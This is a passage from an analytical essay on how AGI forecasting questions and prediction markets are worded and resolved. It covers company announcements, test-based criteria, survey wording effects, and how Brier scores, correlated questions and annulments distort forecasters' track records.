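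This would very probably be enough under the wording of Manifold's 2025 market, which listed Brockman among the executives whose claim would count and didn't require the claim to be official. It would probably fail under Kalshi's "any company" wording, because an executive's personal belief is not an official announcement and "the AGI era" is not an explicit statement that OpenAI has achieved AGI. Kalshi's contract on OpenAI has looser wording, but the resolver must rely on OpenAI itself, and its president had just declined to make the declaration formal.

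The outcome is least certain under Polymarket's 2025 wording. A company's president is surely an official representative, but it is debatable whether he had *announced* anything. The rules also allow the resolver to use a consensus of credible reporting, and reporters differed. Constantin reported that Brockman said Astra qualified as AGI. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) says the model "likely marks the onset" of AGI, while according to the page title of Fried's article, OpenAI says only that Astra "may represent AGI". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) uses Brockman's phrase "the start of the AGI era". Three months earlier, ClearMarket, which grades how clearly contracts will resolve, had given Polymarket's contract for 2026 a C because the contract relied on several sources and had no rule for choosing between them.

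The question would have resolved yes under all four wordings if OpenAI had published the sentence "We have built AGI," even with no change to Astra.

### Reasons to speak and reasons to keep quiet

Critics of the rule object that the company controls the event, so it can announce AGI too early or never. An early announcement can bring in customers and investors. Defenders usually reply that a false claim would be embarrassing, because everyone would rush to test the system and critics would publish its mistakes. Marcus did answer Huang at once. But Huang had named no test, so no result could embarrass him, and a few days of criticism seem to matter little if the claim helps to sell chips.

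The larger problem may be that OpenAI never announces AGI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has played down the term for more than a year. He called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025 and "an irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast days before Astra's launch, as Hermes recounts. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, instead aim to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They plan to define that when the time comes rather than "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. OpenAI could build such a researcher, see it make discoveries, and never call it AGI. Kalshi's contract on OpenAI would then resolve no, although many readers would say the company had succeeded.

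Prices on Kalshi's "any company" contract fit this worry. They rise from 64% for an announcement before 2029 to 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. If no company has announced AGI by the start of 2029, these prices imply a 19% chance of an announcement that year and, failing that, only 7% in 2030. AI will presumably be better in 2030 than in 2029, so the falling chance looks odd if traders are forecasting the technology. It makes more sense if they think that companies that haven't used the word by then will have stopped caring about it. Few people may trade the later dates, though, which could explain the pattern just as well.

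The best defense of the rule is that traders know all this. They are betting on whether a company will make an announcement, so they have to consider its motives, just as traders betting on whether a politician will resign have to consider hers. That is a good answer for traders, and would have been for Microsoft's lawyers in 2025. It doesn't help the accountant deciding whether to retrain, who would have to adjust the market price to remove the effect of the company's motives.

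Insider trading is a more practical problem. An employee who has seen a draft press release knows the outcome before the public does, and a senior executive can cause it. The Information reported that companies were scrambling to stop staff from betting on confidential information, at a time when bets on one OpenAI model release had reached nearly $10 million. Kalshi bars anyone with non-public information, and employees of the sources it uses to verify the outcome, from trading its "any company" contract. Those sources include "company", so the ban apparently covers the staff of whichever firm makes the announcement. The AGI contracts are also small. ClearMarket recorded only $78,000 of trading in Polymarket's contract for 2026, so an executive could not win enough to make a false announcement worthwhile, though a few thousand dollars might tempt a junior employee.

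### Jokes and near misses

A company's staff often talk about AGI, and not always seriously. On Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at … or claim to have AGI*, a trader shared a post by an OpenAI employee. Another trader thought the post was "definitely a joke" but saw a small chance that it should count as a hint. Traders can easily disagree like this in a market on hints, because a joke can also be a hint.

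Question writers can prevent most such arguments by naming the people whose words count, requiring a written statement and listing phrases that don't qualify, as Kalshi did with "AGI-like". Brockman's remarks would still have been hard for the judges who settle disputes, but a trader who had read Kalshi's rules could have predicted that welcoming an era would not be enough. However, strict wording makes a false "no" more likely, because a cautious company can describe its system without using the words that count.

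How Kalshi's "any company" contract resolves can depend on what a company calls its product. Suppose a company sells the imaginary office system, and its chief executive publishes a statement that the company has achieved AGI. The contract resolves yes that afternoon, although the system has no body and misses well-hidden fraud. If the company had instead marketed the same software as a "digital clerk", and no company had claimed to have achieved AGI, the contract would have stayed open while the system took over most of the world's office work.

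## Do forecasters predict the written tests or the idea of AGI?

Readers will probably take the "April 2030" beside Metaculus' question about general AI as the date when forecasters expect AGI. That is right if the forecasters answered the title without reading the criteria, or if the criteria describe AGI as those readers understand it. But if the forecasters read the criteria, and the criteria describe something else, the date is only when they expect a system to meet those criteria. Forecasters disagree about which of these is the case.

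### Working back from a forecast

The calculation for OpenAI's announcement works for any rule. In general:

P(yes) = P(yes if AGI) × P(AGI) + P(yes if no AGI) × P(no AGI)

"AGI" here means that AGI, by the reader's own definition, arrives before the deadline. Since P(no AGI) is 1 − P(AGI), the equation can be solved for the number she wants:

P(AGI) = (P(yes) − P(yes if no AGI)) / (P(yes if AGI) − P(yes if no AGI))

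Suppose forecasters give a 30% chance that a question requiring several hard tests will resolve yes. A reader thinks that if AGI arrived, the question would have only a 60% chance of resolving yes in time, because someone would still have to run the tests. If AGI didn't arrive, she thinks there would be a 5% chance that a lesser system would pass them. Under her assumptions, the forecast implies a (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) ≈ 45% chance of AGI.

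Now suppose a looser question stands at 50%. Almost any AGI would satisfy it, so she gives a yes a 95% chance if AGI arrives and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The implied probability of AGI is (0.50 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) ≈ 31%. The stricter question therefore implies a higher probability of AGI, even though its forecast is lower.

If the forecasters ignored the criteria, however, 30% and 50% were already their beliefs about AGI, and her conversion moved both numbers away from those beliefs. A real crowd probably includes some people who follow the criteria and some who ignore them. Suppose everyone gives AGI a 45% chance, but some forecast the strict question's tests and answer 30%, while others go by the title and answer 45%. The same belief about AGI will then produce a median of 30% if most people forecast the tests and 45% if most go by the title.

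As with OpenAI's announcement, the result depends heavily on her two guesses. If the loose question fell to 25%, the formula would give a negative chance of AGI, which would mean the forecasters consider a false yes less likely than she does. If she guessed 60% and 50% for the two conditional chances, each percentage point in the price would move her answer by ten percentage points.

The small Manifold market on whether Barnett's question is too weak estimates the reverse of one of these guesses, giving a 76% chance that there is no AGI if the question resolves yes. The market's creator counts a system as AGI only if no fundamental limitation would stop it from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war. Someone who accepted the market's estimate and gave Barnett's question a 50% chance of resolving yes by 2030 would see only a 0.24 × 0.50 = 12% chance that it resolves yes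 and AGI exists. To get the total chance of AGI by 2030, they would have to add the chance that AGI arrives while the question is still open.

### One panel, two questions

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked one panel both kinds of question. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They worked in teams and could revise their forecasts until October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out.

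One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists. Another was when a single system would pass four tests: a two-hour adversarial Turing test, questions from many fields, interview-level programming problems and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Barnett's list is similar but has the model car instead of the Atari game. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the median answers.

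| | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | A system passes the tests (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Superforecasters** | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 (2035–2120) |
| **All experts** | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 (2029–2097) |
| **Experts on AI** | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 (2029–2100) |

The groups were small. Between 27 and 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered the question about Bostrom, and only five of those experts specialized in AI. For the tests, there were 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 to 24 experts, nine of whom specialized in AI.

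If we draw a straight line between the 2050 and 2100 figures, the superforecasters gave a 50% chance that Bostrom would say AGI existed by roughly 2077, 17 years after their date for the tests. The experts' date is about 2056, ten years after theirs for the tests. Both groups seem to have expected a system to pass the tests well before Bostrom said that AGI existed. They may have thought such a system could fall short of AGI, or that Bostrom would be slow to recognize it. We can't tell which from the figures, and with so few people and such wide intervals, the gap could be partly chance.

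The superforecasters also may not have taken the question about Bostrom literally. He was born in 1973, and they put most of their probability between 2050 and 2100, when he would be 77 to 127 years old. Many of them probably assumed that someone could answer for him, or treated his name as shorthand for AGI existing.

The teams' written notes are the most direct evidence of how they thought. On the question about tests, one team discussed an item on the list, considering whether "the Turing test requirement could be accomplished within a decade". Another team answering the same question discussed AGI in general, including the hypothesis that "no further theoretical breakthroughs are needed to build AGI".

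After the tournament, the organizers asked participants how likely AGI was by 2070, this time defining it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or a comparably deep transformation. Experts gave it 25%, and the AI specialists among them 20%. The median superforecaster gave it only 13%, according to Hadshar, whereas superforecasters had given even odds to a system passing the tests by 2060.

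Differences between the two exercises might explain part of the gap. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, and people answered it without discussion. At least 44 of its 78 superforecasters had not answered the tournament's question about tests, and those who chose that question may have been more impressed by AI. But a gap this large is probably due in large part to the definition. Replacing all human labor is much harder than passing four tests, and the superforecasters' answers are consistent with that. The comparison can't show what any one person had read. People who spent four months in teams also probably read more carefully than someone who visits Metaculus for five minutes.

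The superforecasters' AGI dates now look too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved on four benchmarks, while specialists gave 24.6%. Superforecasters also gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. In the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one participant gives the superforecasters' AGI dates little weight because they predate ChatGPT and because superforecasters proved their skill on near-term politics. This is a good reason not to plan around 2060, but it matters less here, because people who underestimated AI progress could still distinguish between a list of tests and a philosopher's verdict on whether AGI exists.

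### How the Metaculus dates moved

If forecasters were predicting AGI itself, the dates they gave should generally have moved closer as AI improved, but on the weakly general question those dates moved further away for three years.

| When | Weakly general question | General question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2022** | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| **Early 2023** | January 2026 | – | Metaculus |
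| **February 2025** | 2026 | – | Metaculus |
| **June 2025** | February 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| **September 2025** | April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| **End of October 2025** | October 2027 | – | Anthony |
| **February 2026** | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| **March 2026** | April 2028 | September 2032 | Metaculus; Longterm Wiki |
| **June 2026** | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| **By October 2026** | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |
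| **Early December 2026** | – | April 15, 2030 | Barnett |

In early 2023, forecasters expected weakly general AI in about three years. Three years later, after enormous progress, they still expected it to take about two more years.

One explanation is that the forecasters had read the criteria. They could see that models were getting better at almost everything, but also that nobody was running the Turing test or having a model learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. The change in the two questions' estimates supports this. Between October 2022 and October 2026, the estimate for the general question moved about nine years earlier, while the estimate for the weaker question hardly changed. If both crowds had been forecasting AGI and ignoring the criteria, it's hard to see why only one estimate would have moved so much.

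The estimate may also have moved later because time passed without a yes. In September 2025, the community gave a yes a 25% chance of coming before January 10, 2026, a 50% chance before April 16, 2027, and a 75% chance before May 19, 2030. Suppose one forecaster held those beliefs. Once January 10 passed without a yes, she had to drop the first 25% and rescale the remaining 75%. Half of 75% is 37.5%, so her new median was the date by which she had previously given a yes a 25% + 37.5% = 62.5% chance. If she thought a yes less likely in each later month, that date fell between April 2027 and about November 2028. The community's estimate in March 2026 was April 2028, which is well inside that range, so she could have moved her date a year later without changing her mind about AI.

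A third possibility is that forecasters had become less optimistic about AI in general. The forecast on Barnett's question moved from about 2031 in December 2024 to October 2033 ten months later. That question doesn't include the Atari game, and forecasters had put little probability on 2025, so neither the game nor the passing of time explains much of the change. RemNi's Manifold markets, which have no list of tests, also shifted toward later dates. The probability of AGI before 2028 fell from 47% in early 2025 to 15% in May 2026, though some of that fall may be due to the change of judge.

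Passing time and lower expectations probably explain most of the delay in 2025 and early 2026, and both could have had this effect even if no forecaster had read the tests. The slow movement since 2022 is better evidence that at least some forecasters had read them.

Both estimates moved earlier again in the second half of 2026, the weaker question's by more than nine months and the general one's by over two years. Since the required tests hadn't changed, forecasters must have become more optimistic about AI, about someone running the tests, or both. Barnett's question now displays a dozen "key factors" that users think could move the date, including regulation, power supplies, funding and a blog post from November predicting an intelligence explosion in 2027. None of them mentions the model car, the programming problems or the Turing test, though anyone who took the required tests seriously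 would surely want to know whether somebody was training a robot to assemble the car. But only a few users write these factors, and some are joking, so the list is weak evidence of what the other 1,900 forecasters think.

On another Metaculus question, about how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear, the median forecast was 28 months as of October 2026, with 357 forecasters. Adding this to the date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months *before* the site's date for the first general AI. Medians don't add exactly, and different people answered each question. Still, it would be very strange for superintelligence to come first if "general AI" had its usual meaning. The order makes sense if some forecasters expect a superintelligence to exist before anyone tests it on a model car.

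Forecasters also seem to distinguish between AI passing tests and AI changing the world. In February 2026, the estimate for Barnett's question was April 2033, while Longterm Wiki recorded an estimate of May 2040 for Metaculus' question about "transformative AI". The term usually means AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Only 169 people had answered that question, so the seven-year gap may partly reflect who answered.

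Differences between sites can be harder to interpret. In April 2026, a Manifold market that copies Barnett's criteria showed an expected date of 2036, about three years later than Metaculus. But Manifold shows an average and Metaculus shows a median, and a small chance of a date near 2100 moves an average much more than a median, so Manifold's traders may have agreed with Metaculus almost completely.

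### What forecasters say about the fine print

Forecasters were arguing about this before Barnett's question opened to predictions. In October 2020, in the comments on Linch's *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020* (2020), Matthew van der Merwe warned that the criteria of Metaculus' AGI question were quite different from the usual meaning of AGI, and that nobody knew what proportion of forecasters had read them. Jacob Pfau replied that most Metaculus users were probably used to noticing where a question's wording departs from its intent. In his view, without the *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement the question would be "far from AGI".

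Pfau had also seen users "piling in on the median", or copying the community's forecast. Copying makes the number of people who read the criteria a weaker guide to what the median reflects. If fifty forecasters study the tests and a thousand others copy them, the median reflects the tests even though hardly anyone has read them, but if those fifty went by the title, the copying preserves their mistake.

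On Manifold, a trader called Haiku reports always ignoring "the Turing Test part of the resolution criteria" in questions about AGI, being more interested in whether AI can supplant people than in "historically meaningful tests". Losing play money doesn't deter Haiku, who cares more about "accurate vibes than fake internet points". By contrast, the trader on Manifold's "weak AGI" market who bet 500 on no because of *Montezuma's Revenge* was following the written criteria. Both kinds of trader help set prices on Manifold, and a price doesn't show how many there are of each.

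Critics have also cited the forecast dates as evidence that forecasters overlooked the written tests. In 2024, the Metaculus estimates were around 2027 and 2032. At that time, a judge could expose any mainstream chatbot by raising a topic it would refuse to discuss, and the limit on SAT exams in the training data was another obstacle. Critics said anyone who had read those clauses should have forecast a later date. Their suspicion is reasonable but unproven, because a careful reader might have expected a developer to build a special version for the tests, or Metaculus' administrators to be lenient.

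### Two similar definitions, 69 years apart

The best-known evidence that wording can change a forecast comes from a survey of AI researchers, who were not trading in a market or being scored. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports answers collected in the fall of 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals. The survey randomly assigned each of them one of two questions about machines outperforming people.

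A group of 1,714 respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The other 774 gave dates for "full automation of labor", which requires machines to do the same for every *occupation*. Both definitions included an instruction to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

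The pooled forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task in accounting, they can do accounting, so the date for occupations should be about the same as the date for tasks, or even earlier. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so one unusual sample doesn't explain it.

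Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but suggest several possibilities. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem further off. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that no major disruption would interrupt science. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or supposed that employers would have to adopt the machines, although the definition excluded adoption.

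The way the survey asked for dates also affected the forecasts. Some respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task, and their answers averaged 17 years away. Others saw the same definition but gave probabilities for a set of fixed years, and their answers put the event 34 years away.

Even specialists who write about the survey can misread it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, states that full automation of labor "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but the survey's instruction was "Think feasibility, not adoption". Language models drafted most of the RAND report and people checked it, but the mistake remained.

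Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, though, so rewriting a question can't remove all of it. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

### A newer panel

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts and superforecasters. In April and May 2026, it asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when that would happen. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system could cost at most five times as much as human labor.

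In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that it will happen. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. They were the more cautious group in 2022 but no longer are.

The article's heading gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI, but that date assumes AGI arrives by 2100. If the chance of that is 80%, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%. This is halfway between the 50% and 75% figures, which puts the date at around 2057.

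The same article contains two definitions of AGI. A footnote describes a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is much harder than beating the 90th percentile, the standard in the main text. A panelist who used the footnote's definition would probably give a later date than one who used the main text's.

In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected Barnett's general AI in early 2033, about 17 years before the experts' date. The experts' definition doesn't require robotics, which should make it easier to meet, but it covers every kind of office job at a high standard. The longest of Barnett's tests may take an afternoon, so a system could pass all four and still be unable to run an audit over several weeks. Some of the 17-year gap must come from this difference in definitions, and some from Metaculus users being more optimistic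 about AI than the experts. Nobody has asked both groups the same question, so we can't say how much comes from each.

### How the criteria drop out of reports

Forecasts often reach the public without their criteria. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* describes "superintelligence or AGI" as a single system that could outperform human intelligence "on all fronts". It then cites the institute's panel as evidence that superintelligence will take much longer than technology companies promise. But a system could meet the panel's criteria for AGI while being worse at accounting than a tenth of accountants and unable to lift a box, so someone who expects AGI by those criteria in 2050 hasn't predicted when superintelligence will arrive.

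The institute has made a similar mistake with its own results. In 2025, it asked panelists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that the expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" is different from the probability of rapid progress, just as a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. The institute corrected the wording that December.

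Forecasters also pass on shortened versions. A team in the 2022 tournament wrote in its notes that Metaculus had "AGI by 2042", without mentioning the tests, and used that date as evidence for its own forecast about Bostrom.

The description of Manifold's *Will AGI AI be released after 2027* cites two Metaculus forecasts from different questions. The first, from December 2024, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2031 and was for Barnett's general AI. The second, from December 2025, was October 31, 2027 and was for weakly general AI. The description makes the question clear only for the second forecast, so a trader who read quickly would think that the expected date of AGI had moved more than three years earlier in twelve months. During 2025, the forecast dates for both questions had moved later.

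## What each rule does to calibration and track records

A forecaster who ignores the written criteria and predicts AGI itself will usually score worse for it. The Brier score shows how much worse:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the resolver records a yes and 0 if the resolver records a no. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2032. She gives only a 40% chance of a yes to a question that uses Barnett's four tests, because she doubts that anyone will have a robot build the model car. Her expected scores are:

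if she enters 40%: 0.4 × (0.4 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.4 − 0)² = 0.24

if she enters 80%: 0.4 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.40

Lower is better, so entering her belief about AGI costs her 0.16, which is the square of the gap between 80% and 40%. This holds for any pair of numbers. If *q* is her real probability of a yes and *p* is the number she enters, then:

expected score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

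The first part comes from her own uncertainty, so she can't avoid it. The second part is the penalty for entering anything other than *q*, and it doesn't depend on her probability of AGI. The penalty for a small gap is very small. If she gave the tests a 75% chance instead of 40%, entering 80% would add only 0.0025, and few people would reread the criteria to avoid that.

Resolvers' mistakes have a similar effect. If a resolver records the wrong answer 2% of the time, someone who is certain of a yes should enter 98%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a fixed share of outcomes is recorded wrongly, forecasters can improve their logarithmic score, another common measure, by avoiding answers near 0% and 100%.

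### Why one question can't show calibration

One AGI question can't show whether 70% was the right forecast, and even a hundred unrelated questions leave some doubt. If a forecaster gives each of the hundred a 70% chance and is perfectly calibrated, usually between 61 and 79 will resolve yes. If the true rate for those forecasts is 60%, usually between 50 and 70 will.

Metaculus had this problem in the spring of 2026, when it compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of leading AI bots. After it dropped annulled and flawed questions, 99 remained that both teams had answered. The professionals led by an average of 1.25 points per question, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots, so 99 questions were too few to establish which team was better.

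Good calibration doesn't prove much skill either. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hundred questions, each about whether a particular cardinal will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Giving 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else looks worse calibrated but is much more useful. Similarly, a Metaculus user could enter 30% on every yes-or-no question without reading it and be well calibrated, because about 30% of them resolve yes, according to Bosse and colleagues.

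Bosse and colleagues split the Brier score into a calibration part and a "refinement" part, which measures how well a forecaster distinguishes events that happen from those that don't. In their test, GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5, but GPT-5 had better refinement and a better total score.

### Many questions that share one answer

A site can't fix this by asking about AGI many times. RemNi's markets differ only in their deadlines, so if the moderators decide that a system must learn from experience to count as AGI, that single decision affects every market still open.

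Statisticians have a rough formula for how many independent questions a set of related ones is worth. If there are *n* questions and the correlation between any two outcomes is *r*, then:

independent questions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Twenty markets with a correlation of 0.9 provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent questions, or about 1.9 if the correlation is 0.5. A forecaster who got all twenty right would therefore have given little more evidence of skill than one who got a single market right.

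Related questions also reward gambling. Suppose ten AGI questions all depend on whether resolvers will count a system without a body, which nobody can predict better than chance. An honest forecaster who enters 50% on each is certain to get a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who enters 100% on each gets either 0, the best possible score, or 1, the worst. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, which is twice as bad, but half the time the gambler beats every honest forecaster. If a hundred people gamble, some entering 100% on every question and others 0%, one group will have perfect records that aren't evidence of any knowledge of AI.

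Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem with questions that depended on the 2024 US presidential election. They also quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who chose his answers to maximize his chance of winning.

### Early yeses and late noes

A question about whether AGI will arrive before 2036 can resolve yes on any day, but it can't resolve no until 2036. Until then, forecasters' records will include such questions only if they resolved yes.

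Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of a hundred unrelated milestones a 30% chance of happening before 2036. By 2030, perhaps twelve have happened. Her record then shows twelve forecasts resolved yes and none resolved no, so she looks far too cautious although she made no mistake.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrated this with a simulated forecaster who knew every true probability and still seemed to forecast too low. He then examined 435,259 real forecasts on 2,018 Metaculus questions that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of the questions had deadlines after that date, but including them raised the share that resolved yes at any given forecast by about 1.5 percentage points. Leaving out questions whose deadlines haven't passed fixes the problem, and Metaculus corrects for it in its public track record.

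Questions that each cover a single year instead make doubters look better than they should. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 1% chance every year and another gives it 10%, and it arrives in the tenth year. After nine years, the doubter's average Brier score is 0.0001 and the other's is 0.01, so the doubter looks a hundred times better. After the tenth year, the averages are 0.098 and 0.090, and the doubter's score is the worse one. Everyone who gave a very low chance to an announcement of AGI in 2025 now has an excellent score on that question, but that score doesn't yet show who is right about AGI.

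### Two disputed forecasts out of ten

The judgment of whoever resolves disputed forecasts can change a track record as much as the forecasts do. Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions about AI and gives each an 80% chance. Six clearly come true, two clearly fail, and two are disputed. In one of the disputed predictions, she said an AI would "do the work of an accountant", and her office's AI system now keeps accounts well but misses carefully hidden fraud.

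| How the two disputed forecasts count | Hit rate | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| **As failures** | 6 of 10, or 60% | 0.28 |
| **Not at all** | 6 of 8, or 75% | 0.19 |
| **As successes** | 8 of 10, or 80% | 0.16 |

If the disputed forecasts count as successes, she is perfectly calibrated. If they count as failures, she would have done better to answer 50% every time, which always scores 0.25. Every row has the same forecasts and the same AI systems.

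The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them in public the next. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. It gives its success rate as 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for the partly right predictions. Full credit for those would raise the rate to 67%. The report justifies each verdict, so a skeptical reader can regrade the list.

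### Tetlock's almost-right experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made the largest study of how experts treat their failed predictions. According to Tschoegl and Armstrong's (2007) *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and by 2003 he had collected 82,361 forecasts. He placed the experts on a scale from "hedgehogs", who explain the world with one big idea, to "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them, and found that foxes forecast more accurately.

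Some experts who had been wrong said the event had almost happened, and others said it hadn't happened *yet*. Some admitted the mistake but said it was the right one to make because it erred on the safe side. A forecaster whose date for AGI had passed could make any of these excuses.

Tetlock adjusted his scoring to account for the experts' excuses. One adjustment, which he called "fuzzy-set", gave experts partial credit when they claimed a near miss. In a simple version, if an expert had given 80% to an event that didn't happen, the scorer might record the outcome as 0.3 instead of 0, which would improve her Brier score from 0.64 to 0.25.

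This credit helped hedgehogs more than foxes, because hedgehogs had more misses to excuse. But LeCompte explains in *Expert Political Judgment*, his chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, that only implausibly generous credit closed the gap between them. Tetlock also adjusted for forecasts whose outcomes the experts disputed, but this didn't help hedgehogs catch up, since the two groups disputed outcomes about equally often. Adjusting for question difficulty didn't close the gap either.

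Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts often called their own failures near misses, but almost none of them excused a rival's failed prediction. A scorer who accepts such claims has to accept them from everyone, or the forecasters who complain most will get the most credit.

Tetlock's results suggest that generous grading rarely changes which forecasters rank highest when there are tens of thousands of forecasts. AGI forecasters have far fewer, and those who predicted early dates may dispute outcomes more often. While AI keeps improving, they can nearly always point to a system that comes close, whereas forecasters who predicted late dates have no reason to dispute a No resolution.

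### How often questions end without an answer

Bosse and colleagues estimate that Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions across all subjects. That is about twice the rate they estimate for the questions their software wrote.

Figures for AI alone are scarcer. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of questions on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reported that 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Some of the other 42 had deadlines more than six years away and weren't due yet, so they can't all be counted as ambiguous.

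Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which 421 people answered eleven questions. One question, about the risk level OpenAI would assign to its models' ability to persuade people, ended without an answer because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. One in eleven is about 9%, close to Metaculus' general rate, but a single question can't establish a rate for AI. It does show that a question relying on a company's own statements can fail if the company stops making them.

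Annulling a question can also waste a lot of work. The Metaculus question *When will an AI program be better than humans*, which was about making forecasts on the site, drew 185 forecasters and 97 comments. The community's estimate was August 2032 when Metaculus annulled the question, so none of the forecasters received a score.

The possibility of annulment changes the best forecast to enter. Suppose a forecaster thinks a question has a 30% chance of a yes, a 50% chance of a no and a 20% chance of annulment. Since an annulled question doesn't count, she should enter her probability of a yes among the cases that do, which is 0.30 / 0.80 = 37.5%. Someone who read that as her overall probability of a yes would overestimate it by 7.5 points.

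A resolver is probably most likely to annul a question when a system is borderline, because disagreement about whether it is AGI is a good reason to annul. Forecasters' track records would then include the easy cases but not the ones that tested whether they understood what AGI would look like.

### How accurate AI forecasts have been

Most of Open Philanthropy's questions resolved before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so Prieto's results are dated. He found that Metaculus users did only slightly better than chance on these questions, and worse than on the site's other numerical questions, despite prize money. They underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of new research papers. These errors roughly cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no overall bias.

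Another critic called Metaculus' record on yes-or-no AI questions "near chance". Metaculus replied that its average Brier score on them was 0.207, clearly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always entering 50%. But if AI questions resolve yes about 30% of the time, as the site's questions generally do, always entering 30% would score 0.21, which is almost as good as Metaculus' score.

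In the 2025 survey, the median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly accurate. Forecasters expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and the actual best was 40.7%. They did worse on Epoch AI's other topics. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

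### The four rules compared

| | Can others check the scores? | Do good scores show skill about AGI? | What happens if the resolution is late or disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated-test rule** | Yes, from the criteria and the test results | Only about the listed abilities, and about whether anyone will run the tests | Money waits for the slowest test |
| **Own-view rule** | No, unless the forecaster publishes her reasons | Possibly, if she grades honestly | Nothing, since strangers have no common outcome to bet on |
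| **Judge rule** | Others can check the arithmetic but not the judgment | Partly, mixed with skill at reading the judge | Prices follow hints about what the judge will decide |
| **Announcement rule** | Yes, usually on the same day | Very little, since companies choose their words | A dispute over wording can decide the whole payout |

No rule does well in both of the first two columns. Anyone can check a score that depends on a press release, but that score mostly measures how well the forecaster understands the company. The own-view rule measures what the forecaster cares about, but outsiders have to trust her because she both makes the forecast and decides how it resolves.

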